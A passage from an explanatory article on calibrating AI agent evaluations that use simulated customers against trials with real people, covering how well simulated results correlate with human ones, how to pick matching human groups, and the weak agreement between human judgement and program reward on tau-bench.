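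Individual conversations are hard to predict because the same task can succeed with one person and fail with the next. Suppose an agent succeeds 64% of the time on average, and its success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Even if the agent had exactly the same success rate with simulated customers as with people on every task, the result of one simulated conversation would have a correlation of only about 0.39 with the result of one human conversation. Averaging 20 simulated conversations per task would raise this to about 0.60. Repeating each simulation is therefore an easy improvement, as it was for Badithela and colleagues' robot.

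The people must also resemble the agent's real users. Seshadri and colleagues found differences between groups of speakers, so a correction from one group could be badly wrong for another. Zhou and colleagues add that coding, web, research and clinical settings each need their own comparison with people. They also recommend evaluating a simulator on different human conversations from those used to improve it.

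Finally, the correction is only as good as the real outcome it uses. If a developer cares about people's own judgement of success, that judgement should be the Y in the paired trials, with the program's reward in simulation as f. The estimate would still be right on average. But people's judgement often disagreed with the program's reward on τ-bench, and because the two are weakly related, the simulated runs would only slightly reduce the number of conversations with people that the developer needs.
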